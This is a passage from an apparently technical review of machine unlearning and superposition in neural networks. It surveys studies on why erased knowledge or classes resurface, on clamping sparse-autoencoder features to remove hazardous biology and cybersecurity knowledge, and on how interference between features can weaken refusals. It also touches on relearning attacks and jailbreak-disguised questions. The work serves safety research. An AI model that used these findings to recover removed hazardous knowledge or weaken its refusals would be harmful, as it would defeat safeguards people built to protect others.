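B faded in the same way when it started at right angles to A, because it still disturbed other outputs and the formula depends on the total disturbance, not on the overlap with any one feature. If B had lain entirely along directions that did not affect the other outputs, the last term would have been zero and this pressure would have disappeared.

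Interference therefore helped to erase B in this experiment, which is the opposite of what the superposition account of failed unlearning requires. But it did so only when some training inputs contained B. B's contribution kept its full length when B never appeared, and a retain set that contains little of the forgotten material is closer to that case.

The tree probe still reached an AUROC of 0.718 after the linear probe had fallen to chance. A likely reason is that about 21% of inputs ($0.9^{15}$) contain none of the 15 other features. For these inputs, the activations are exactly zero without B and slightly nonzero with it. A decision tree can detect this difference, whereas in a linear probe the much larger effects of the other features swamp it. A tree that detected B perfectly in these inputs and guessed in the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.68. Adding noise at a tenth of the activations'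 original size reduced the tree probe's AUROC to 0.506, so the remaining signal was real but very faint.

Samanta and colleagues recommend three checks for anyone testing whether a feature has gone:

1. Test inputs that lack the feature as well as inputs that contain it.
2. Measure the size of the output separately from how well it detects the feature and how accurately it rebuilds the feature's strength.
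3. State which weights were free to change.

They warn that their results do not show that unlearning in language models works the same way. When they raised the bias of a suppressed token in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the token's average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so the increase doesn't show whether the model had recovered the ability to use the token correctly.

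### Changes near the output

Material can also come back if unlearning mainly changes the last layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens in language models, since a small change near the output can greatly alter the probabilities while leaving earlier representations intact. This fits their finding that the main direction of Yi-6B's activations barely changed in any layer after a single removal request, but they did not test the explanation by restricting unlearning to the last layers.

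Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran that test on image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 by giving that class random labels. When they trained only the final layer, accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and was 93.4% on the others. Training the whole network gave almost the same result, zero and 92.9%. Changing the final layer is therefore enough to pass the usual test of forgetting, even though it leaves every earlier representation unchanged.

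They call the cause a mismatch between features and classifier. In a well-trained network, the weights for each class point towards that class's average activations. Under idealized assumptions, including fixed activations, they prove that gradient ascent reverses the direction of the forgotten class's weights and changes the other classes' weights much less. The forgotten images still form a distinct group, but the final layer no longer labels them correctly. This mismatch doesn't require superposition, and ResNet-18's final layer has 512 dimensions for only ten classes.

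Gao and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the unlearned network's activations, using labelled images from all ten classes, to see how much information remained. The table compares the classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class with the network's own accuracy. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forgotten class with normal training on the others, and SCRUB trains the network to move away from its original answers on the forgotten class.

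| Network | Its own accuracy on the forgotten class | New classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% |

The last row is the baseline for the others. That network had never seen the class but still supported 77.4% accuracy, because features learned from other images help in recognizing new ones. The result for random labels is well above this baseline, so that network probably kept something specific to the forgotten class. The results for SCRUB and NegGrad+ are below it, so they don't provide such evidence. In one test on CIFAR-100, the network trained without the class did better than the original, at 85.2% against 75.0%.

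Gao and colleagues propose preventing the mismatch by setting each class's output weights to the average activations of that class. This can make forgetting deeper, but it can also prevent the network from forgetting. With UNSIR, a method that damages the forgotten class with noise and then repairs the rest of the network, it reduced the new classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 31.2%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.8%. With random labels, however, the network still classified 80.7% of the forgotten images correctly.

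### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore forgotten classes without any retraining. They used sparse autoencoders to find features specific to a class in a vision transformer, then copied those features from the original network into the unlearned one. For each chosen feature $j$, they changed its activation in the unlearned network, $z_j$, to

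$$z_j + 10\,(z_j^{\text{orig}} - z_j)$$

where $z_j^{\text{orig}}$ is its activation in the original network for the same image. They then let the unlearned network's remaining layers process the result. They interpret a recovery in accuracy as evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

Most of the 12 methods failed this test in at least one layer. After training with random labels, accuracy on birds, the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, rose from zero to 100% in all three layers tested. EU-K, which resets some layers, was the only method whose accuracy stayed at zero in every layer tested on both datasets.

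The test restores features from the original network, so recovery shows that the later layers can still respond to those features, but it doesn't show that the unlearned network had kept them. Resetting the later layers could also make recovery fail even if earlier layers still represented the class.

Jang and colleagues also took a network pretrained on a large image collection and trained it on the nine classes other than birds. Restoring the bird features raised its accuracy on birds from zero to as much as 99.6%. They attribute this to features inherited from pretraining, but neither training stage taught the network which of its ten outputs meant "bird". A tenfold change may instead have pushed the activations so far from the other nine classes that the unused output scored highest.

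The first of Samanta and colleagues' checks would help here, because the high accuracy would not be evidence of recovered knowledge if the same intervention also made the model classify photographs of trucks as "birds". Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only for the forgotten class.

### Neurons that learn to suppress

Unlearning may add new activity that works against an answer while leaving much of the activity that supported it in place. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters, after making them unlearn facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The product is positive for neurons that support the answer and negative for those that work against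 it.

With most unlearning methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. Under gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, positive influence fell mainly in the last layers. Negative influence grew most in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

Yang and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer into a choice between the correct answer and a random wrong one. A model that had lost the fact should choose correctly about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the choice was correct only about 20% of the time in many later layers. The model must have kept some information about the right answer to avoid it this consistently, unless training had made the words used in those answers less likely in general.

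SSIUU was developed to test whether suppression makes relearning easier. It adds a term to gradient difference that discourages negative influence from growing. The table shows Llama 3.2's accuracy on forgotten questions after retraining on either a tenth of the forget set or 1,000 unrelated instructions. In the first case, the model was tested on the rest of the forget set.

| Unlearning method | After retraining on part of the forget set | After retraining on unrelated instructions |
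|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% |

Yang and colleagues counted only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so accuracy starts at zero. Because each question has three possible answers, a model that merely began to guess would reach about 33%. In this table, only gradient ascent and gradient difference clearly exceed that level, and only after retraining on part of the forget set. Unrelated instructions restored knowledge in one case, when Qwen reached 63.6% after gradient ascent.

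SSIUU and gradient difference share an unlearning objective, so the fall from 48.1% to 14.8% is good evidence that suppression contributes to relearning, although SSIUU's added term may also have changed the weights in other ways. This explanation does not require superposition. Overlap could make suppression more likely by making removal harder, but Yang and colleagues did not measure overlap.

### Distillation after unlearning

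If relearning is fast because the original weights still contain useful structure, moving the model's behaviour into new weights should slow relearning. Distillation does this by training a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to separate a model's behaviour from the contents of its weights.

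Researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on Korean and English text.

When Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. The other student learned at about the same rate as the teacher, which had never been trained on Korean. They found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Models with nearly identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in how easily they relearn.

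This is strong evidence that the old weights matter, but it doesn't show what in them speeds up relearning. Starting from random weights removes hidden features, late-layer changes and neurons that suppress the material all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A shortage of dimensions can't fully explain the faster relearning, since both students had the same number of dimensions.

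Developers rarely have a teacher that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Distillation into random weights slowed relearning in every case, sometimes to nearly the rate of a model trained without the material. The benefit was smallest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forgotten problems right.

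Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation. If $\theta$ is the list of weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the model slower to relearn but required more training to repair. At the strongest settings, the small models resisted relearning about as well as models retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

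Lee and colleagues then applied a milder version to Gemma 2 2B, setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 and adding no noise, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its score on the general knowledge test MMLU was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model needed more distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

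## What does switching off single features show?

If superposition makes one behaviour hard to separate from another, switching off a single feature should disturb others whose directions overlap with it. In feature ablation, researchers find a feature with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and remove its contribution from the language model's activations. This often has side effects, but an SAE's features are only estimates of the model's own, so the side effects may come from the model or from errors in the SAE.

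### What an ablation changes

Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and let $f_i$ be how strongly the SAE finds it active. Ablation changes the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h - f_i\, d_i$$

The readout of another feature $j$ is $d_j \cdot h$, so the ablation changes it by

$$-f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

Suppose that feature $i$ is active at 2, feature $j$ is active at 1, their cosine is 0.3 and no other feature is active. Ablating $i$ lowers the readout of $j$ from 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 to 1, which is the true activation of $j$. The ablation has therefore removed interference and made the readout more accurate. It harms the model only if later layers depend on the extra 0.6.

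Many experiments instead clamp a feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value $c$. The readout of $j$ then changes by $(c - f_i)(d_i \cdot d_j)$. Clamping feature $i$ at −20 lowers the readout of $j$ by 6.6, eleven times as much as ablation does. Even at a cosine of 0.03, the clamp would lower it by 0.66, so strong clamps can cause serious interference between features that barely overlap.

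Ablation and clamping happen while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without these interventions. Other methods train the weights until the feature is less active on certain texts. Training can achieve this by changing any earlier part of the network, and the formula no longer predicts the side effects.

### Clamping features for hazardous biology

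*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) was an early attempt at unlearning with SAEs in two small Gemma models. The paper used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

One feature in Gemma 2B was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. With this feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats a probability above 99%. That probability began to fall only when the feature was clamped to a value between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer an equally high probability. Clamping the feature to values as low as −30 did not reduce accuracy on unrelated questions.

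Clamping 10 or more features in Gemma 2 2B removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text.

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) reduced the side effects by clamping only when an input looks hazardous. Their method, dynamic SAE guardrails, measures the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If this share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, it clamps the selected features throughout the input. Otherwise it changes nothing. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also makes clamping depend on the input.

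The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on questions that the original model always answered correctly. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that removed as much hazardous knowledge as possible while keeping at least 99% accuracy on the unrelated questions.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping whenever a feature is active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
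| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

With the guardrails, accuracy on the targeted questions is close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when Muhamed and colleagues turned off the check on inputs and applied strong clamps to every one, accuracy on unrelated questions fell. Clamping is still disruptive, and the check limits the damage by keeping clamps off unrelated inputs.

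They also fine-tuned models on the hazardous questions. RMU alone soon lost its effect, and with the guardrails alone, accuracy slowly rose. RMU combined with the guardrails kept accuracy near 25% through all ten passes over the questions. The combined result is good evidence that the guardrails kept blocking the answers, but it is little evidence of whether the model still had the knowledge.

### Training the weights to suppress features

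Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) developed CRISP, which makes the change permanent. It selects features that are much more active on hazardous texts than on harmless ones from the same field. It then uses LoRA to make these features less active on the hazardous texts while keeping the activations on the harmless texts close to their original values. The next table shows the results for biology, with fluency scored from 0 to 2.

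| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

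CRISP preserved ordinary biology knowledge much better than RMU at a similar level of forgetting. However, CRISP's training also penalizes changes on harmless texts, so it can repair damage that a run-time edit would leave. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that the hazardous features were separate from the others. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hazardous knowledge may remain in the model, and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

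*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses SAE directions to guide changes to the weights. On cybersecurity questions disguised with four kinds of jailbreak, accuracy was 13.59% lower with this method than with run-time clamping, but only 2.83% lower than with RMU. Most of the advantage over clamping may therefore come from changing the weights, rather than from using SAE directions to guide the change.

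Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, try to make a model process a famous person's name as it would an unfamiliar one. They train it to weaken SAE features that are typically active on familiar names and to strengthen those typically active on unfamiliar names. After training, the person's SAE features resemble those of an unknown person, which gradient ascent and NPO do not reliably achieve. But the training targets those same features, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model has lost the facts about the person.

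### One French feature in Gemma 3

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's ability to write French but left its comprehension of French and its general reasoning intact. The paper concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

Judged only by its output in French, the model would have seemed to have forgotten the language. The result resembles the silent output in Samanta and colleagues' toy network, where a usable signal remained behind a threshold. The explanation here need not involve a threshold, because comprehension may use other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists at least 11 French features across seven layers of Llama 3.2 1B. One promotes place names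 such as Marseille and Bordeaux, and another promotes common words such as "même" and "jamais".

The lack of side effects on reasoning also shows that ablating a feature need not cause broad damage. The French feature may still have shared dimensions with other features, because removing an overlapping feature can leave the others working normally, as in the example with readouts of 1.6 and 1.

### Safety features and the language of the answer

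In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) tested whether overlap between directions predicts side effects. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages. For each language, they found the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. To measure overlap between two groups, they took each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other group and averaged the results.

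Upadhyaya and Sikdar first ablated the harm features on Hindi prompts during the first 100 tokens of the answer. The cosine between harm and Hindi features was 0.518 in Llama, 0.541 in Qwen and 0.041 in Gemma. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma kept answering in Hindi. The share of fully fluent answers was 76.1% in Llama, 79.3% in Qwen and 95.4% in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar say that fluency falls as the cosine rises, but Qwen has both a slightly higher cosine and slightly more fluent answers than Llama, so the clear contrast is between Gemma and the other two models.

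In another experiment, they ablated the harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones.

| Model | Cosine between Vietnamese and Chinese safety features | Change in share of lines in Vietnamese | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.028 | −0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma | 0.223 | −5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen | 0.809 | −61.3 points | 64% |

The order of the models fits the prediction, but there are only three, and they differ in many ways besides their cosines. Qwen's Chinese harm features also had a cosine of 0.466 with its features for the Chinese language, so inserting the harm features may have pushed the model towards Chinese directly.

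A follow-up test is more informative because it varied the overlap by choosing different features. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar used safety features at right angles to the language features, the share of Vietnamese changed by only about one point. But harmful answers also fell less, by 12.4% compared with 20.4% for the original features. The share of Vietnamese may have held steady because the directions no longer overlapped, or partly because the edit affected the model less overall.

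### Turning up a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened a feature instead of switching it off. They looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then clamped one at a high value to make the model refuse more often. The refusal figures below come from the WildGuard benchmark. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

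| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, a clamp that raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% also lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the test answers, so extra refusals can't explain the lower test scores.

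As a control, O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini. Test scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is therefore not specific to refusal. It may follow from forcing any feature to be strongly active all the time, rather than from refusal being deeply entangled with general ability.

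### Superposition or a poor dictionary?

The set of directions that an SAE learns is often called its dictionary, and a poor one can produce side effects of its own. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part it misses. Edits to features can't reach this part, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, so knowledge stored there survives any ablation.

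Discarding $\varepsilon$ also makes the model's predictions worse. When Farrell and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, without editing any features, the prediction error rose by 0.86, which means that the probability of the correct token typically fell by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues added $\varepsilon$ back after each edit, so its loss can't explain the side effects they found. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only the reconstruction, without adding $\varepsilon$ back. Since they used different SAEs for Gemma than for the other models, some of the differences between models could come from how much each SAE missed.

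An SAE can also merge features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents chemistry and weapons along directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, at right angles to each other, but the two subjects often appear together. A small SAE might learn one direction for both, $d = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating it at a strength of 1 lowers each readout by about 0.71. An experimenter who ablated $d$ to remove the weapons feature would also damage the chemistry feature, even though the model had no superposition. *Feature Hedging* (2025) identifies correlated features as a cause of failure in narrow SAEs.

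When a feature is active on text that its description doesn't cover, it is hard to tell whether the feature or the description is at fault. Automatic descriptions linked one of CRISP's hazardous features in Gemma 2 2B to flowers, but it was also active on text about viral replication. Another was linked to financial crises, but it was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have entangled these concepts or that the descriptions may be incomplete.

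Feature splitting causes the opposite problem. When a feature is split across several directions, ablating one leaves the others in place, so the ablation seems to have little effect. This could explain why setting the natural-selection feature to zero did nothing. Another SAE may also have different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE can function well even if its features are not reproducible.

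A larger dictionary could help tell these possibilities apart. O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small one, with 24,576 features, and suggest that finer features might allow more precise steering. If side effects shrank steadily as the dictionary grew, the dictionary would be the more likely cause.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how well the geometry of a dictionary predicts the side effects of steering. For 300 features in each of four language models, Duan added the feature's direction to the activations at a strength of 1 and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2 small, features with close neighbours in the dictionary disturbed more of these later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47, as we would expect if features overlap.

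The pattern wasn't general. In Pythia 70M, geometry alone hardly predicted this count. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single predictor was how strongly a feature's direction directly affected the output scores. Side effects in Llama remained predictable with a dictionary four times as large, so the relationship doesn't depend on one size of SAE. But Duan's experiments changed neither the model's geometry nor the meanings of its features, and close neighbours in a dictionary can be parts of one concept that the SAE has split.

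Duan's derivation also explains why cosines between SAE directions may be a poor guide. For a small edit of size $\alpha$ along $d_i$, a later feature $u_j$ changes by approximately

$$\alpha\, \nabla_h u_j \cdot d_i$$

The gradient $\nabla_h u_j$ is the direction the later feature is sensitive to. It depends on the current input and all the layers in between, and it need not resemble any direction in the SAE at the edited layer.

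Later layers might also compensate for an ablation. If two pathways support the same answer, one can preserve it when an experimenter blocks the other. An experimenter who sees only a small change in the output would then underestimate how much the model normally uses the ablated feature. Duan counted disturbed features, but that count doesn't show whether the changes restored the original answer or moved the model further from it. Farrell and colleagues proposed studying how their edits affect later layers as future work.

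Large edits raise the opposite concern, because they can activate pathways that the model normally doesn't use. The natural-selection feature never exceeded 10.88 on the biology data, and an SAE feature of this kind is never negative, so at −20 the model was processing activations unlike any the SAE could assign to natural text. The answer may have changed because later layers responded strangely to these activations, not because the model lacked the knowledge it needed.

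Farrell and colleagues tested this by intervening when the biology features were active, but clamping randomly chosen features instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to general text prediction, so the particular directions mattered. In Gemma 2B, however, the random features worked just as well. The SAE may have served mainly to detect biology questions in that model, and almost any large disturbance could then spoil the answer.

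### When the selected direction matters more to other text

A feature may be clearly more active on the forget set yet have a direction that matters more to the retain set. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) showed this in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

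They selected features by how much larger their squared activations were on cybersecurity texts than on general texts. They then trained the model to shrink the part of its activations that lay along the selected directions, measured by its squared length (energy). An SAE feature leaves out negative values but energy includes them, so the two steps measure different things.

Training that reduces the energy along a feature's direction can act mostly on retain text, even when the feature's activations make it look like a good target. Suppose an SAE feature has unit direction $u$ and activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot h)$, with $h = u$ on a forget text and $h = -3u$ on a retain text. The activation is 1 on the forget text and 0 on the retain text, but the energy along $u$ is 1 on the forget text and 9 on the retain text.

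Seo and Kim found the same reversal in the real model, in tests on 16 texts of each kind that they had not used to select features. The table shows the forget-set value minus the retain-set value, summed over three layers. The two columns have different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

| Stage of writing | Difference in squared feature activation | Difference in energy along the selected directions |
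|---|---|---|
| Early | +457 | −905 |
| Middle | +364 | −332 |
| Late | +342 | +946 |

Superposition could contribute to this reversal, because interference can give general text a lot of energy along a direction even when the SAE feature is inactive. But the example with $u$ produces the reversal with only one direction, so the reversal alone isn't evidence of superposition.

The problem also depends on the method. Run-time ablation subtracts $f_i d_i$, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive, and CRISP trains on the feature activations. But a method that suppresses everything along a direction can alter the model's activations even when the feature is inactive.

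Seo and Kim compared the selected directions with random ones. At one fairly strong setting, they obtained the following accuracies. Guessing would give 25% on both tests.

| Directions suppressed | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random choice of SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Switching off random directions lowered cybersecurity accuracy about two thirds as much as switching off the selected features did. Switching off the selected features also did more damage to general knowledge. When the model had to write out its answers to 100 cybersecurity questions, it left 91 blank with the selected features switched off and 90 blank with random directions switched off. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of the ability to answer at all.

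### What ablation can establish about superposition

Ablating a direction can show that it influences a behaviour, provided that ablating random directions of similar strength has less effect. The success of concept ablation fine-tuning against emergent misalignment is evidence of this kind. A direction can have this influence with or without superposition.

Side effects can be evidence of overlap only if they match the geometry. The formula predicts that ablating a feature will lower the readouts of features that have a positive cosine with it and raise the readouts of features that have a negative one. There is no reason to expect general damage to the model to follow this pattern. Duan's measures of crowding and disturbance used absolute values, so they don't test the predicted signs.

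Even if the signs matched, the overlap could come from either crowding or shared meaning. Hindi and harmful answers in Hindi, for example, might overlap because their meanings are related. An ablation measures the effect of changing a direction, but doesn't show why two features are close together.

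## How can superposition be told apart from other causes of failure?

To show that superposition causes a failure, researchers have to change how much features overlap, or predict from the overlap which inputs will fail. Four tests do this, and researchers have run versions of all four on toy networks or synthetic data, but only parts of them on language models.

### Change the overlap and keep everything else the same

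The most direct test is to train several models on the same data with the same method but with different amounts of superposition. Each model then gets the same safety training or unlearning, followed by the same attacks. If models with more superposition fail more often, despite having similar capacity and equal accuracy before the attack, superposition is a likely cause. If the failure rate doesn't change with the amount of superposition, superposition is probably not responsible for that failure.

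Superposition is hard to change on its own. Narrowing a layer increases superposition but also reduces capacity, which is why Stevinson and colleagues compared equally crowded toy networks of two widths. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduces superposition. But dropout also trains a network to work with missing activations, which could make it more robust regardless of any change in superposition.

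Adversarial training is a worse choice because it trains robustness directly. In Elimadi's toy networks, it removed the features that an attacker could easily overwrite, and the remaining features tended to point in opposite directions. It therefore changed which features the network represented and how they were arranged, as well as their number. Elimadi also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks over only a narrow range of sparsity, leaving out the levels at which both dropped most features or both kept all of them.

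The choice of measure also matters, because features per dimension describes a whole layer, while a refusal depends on how much other features overlap with one direction. Ahnouch and Elaachak prove that swapping the directions of two groups of features can change how much a safety feature overlaps with one of the groups without changing any overall measure of crowding.

They also trained 24 toy networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions and analysed the 19 that represented enough features. Among networks in which all features mattered equally, the number of features per dimension explained 82% of the variation in error under attack. When they added networks in which some features mattered more than others, this ratio explained only 11%. In those added networks, the most important feature typically had about a quarter as much interference as the median feature. If a language model's refusal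 feature is similarly shielded from interference, the average amount of superposition would be a poor guide to how easily refusals fail.

The language-model study closest to this test is by Wybitul and colleagues, who varied entanglement while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. But entanglement is broader than superposition, so their result doesn't show whether a shortage of dimensions was the cause.

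### Predict which prompts will fail

The second test uses the interference formula. For each prompt, researchers multiply the activation of every feature unrelated to harm by its cosine with the refusal direction and add up the results. They record these totals as predictions before looking at the model's answers. If interference causes the failures, refusals should fail most often on the prompts with the most negative totals.

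Interpreting a successful prediction requires two comparisons. The first replaces the feature directions with random ones to check that the features themselves matter. The second uses pairs of features matched for meaning. Suppose that sailing and gardening are equally unrelated to harm, but the sailing feature has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal direction and the gardening feature has a cosine of zero. If interference is the cause, adding sailing to a harmful request should weaken the refusal more than adding gardening. If the feature directions predict better than random ones but fail on matched pairs, shared meaning is a better explanation than interference.

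A failed prediction could mean that interference isn't the cause or that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) found the wrong directions. To check the SAE, researchers can add some of its features to the activations at known strengths and see whether the model refuses less often, as predicted from the cosines. If adding the features has no effect, the SAE's directions may be wrong, so the failed prediction is only weak evidence against superposition.

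The predictions must keep the signs of the cosines. In one synthetic test, Ahnouch and Elaachak tried to identify the pairs of translations on which a refusal decision differed. The signed total had an AUROC of 0.966 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.588 for a summary of overlap that ignored signs and 0.707 for the distance between the two sets of activations. The first figure is high almost by construction, since the signed total determines how far the score moves. But the unsigned summary's poor result is a reason for caution about language-model studies that report only average or highest similarities.

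The test is fairer if researchers look for failing prompts using paraphrases, translations and attacks found without gradients, because gradient-based attacks can match the geometry even when features don't overlap.

### Isolate one feature

A third approach is to place one feature at right angles to all the others and leave the rest overlapping. If interference causes failures, attacks that work through the other features should no longer affect the isolated one but should still affect the rest. Stevinson and colleagues saw this pattern when they isolated one class in a toy network.

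Researchers could isolate the refusal direction by penalizing its overlap with other directions during safety training. This should use little of the model's capacity, because it would take up only one of several thousand dimensions. They would also need a control model in which the same penalty isolates an irrelevant direction, in case the penalty itself makes training more robust.

If refusals still fail after isolation, two causes are possible besides a failure of learning. The model may have learned to refuse along a different direction, which researchers can check by removing the isolated direction and seeing whether refusals stop. Later layers may also mix the features again, as Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments suggest, so isolation in one layer may not be enough.

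Researchers can approximate this test without retraining. They estimate how much the unrelated features lower the refusal readout on each prompt, then add that amount back along the refusal direction. Adding anything along this direction makes refusals more likely, so the control should add the same amounts, shuffled among the prompts. If interference causes the failures, the unshuffled amounts should restore more refusals than the shuffled ones.

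### Read the same activations differently

The last test changes how the activations are read without changing the activations themselves. Ahnouch and Elaachak develop it for cases where a model refuses a request in English but answers a faithful translation. They decide in advance which prompts should be treated the same, such as translations of one request, and measure how much the refusal score varies across them, which they call drift.

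Let $v$ be the direction along which the model writes the safety feature, and let $n_1, n_2, \dots$ be nuisance directions, such as those that change with the language. A reader is a direction $r$ along which the score is measured. It must satisfy $r \cdot v = 1$, so that it still responds fully to the safety feature. Its exposure is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (r \cdot n_i)^2}$$

which is zero if the reader ignores every nuisance. The lowest exposure that any reader can achieve is $\chi$. To calculate it, they first define the leverage $\ell$, which measures how far the safety direction stands apart from the nuisances:

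$$S = vv^\top + \sum_i n_i n_i^\top, \qquad \ell = v^\top S^{+} v$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the inverse of $S$, or its pseudoinverse if $S$ has no inverse. For every permitted reader, $r^\top S r$ equals 1 plus the squared exposure. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(r \cdot v)^2 \le (r^\top S r)\,\ell$, and the left side is 1. The squared exposure is therefore at least $1/\ell - 1$, and one reader reaches this limit, so

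$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{\ell} - 1$$

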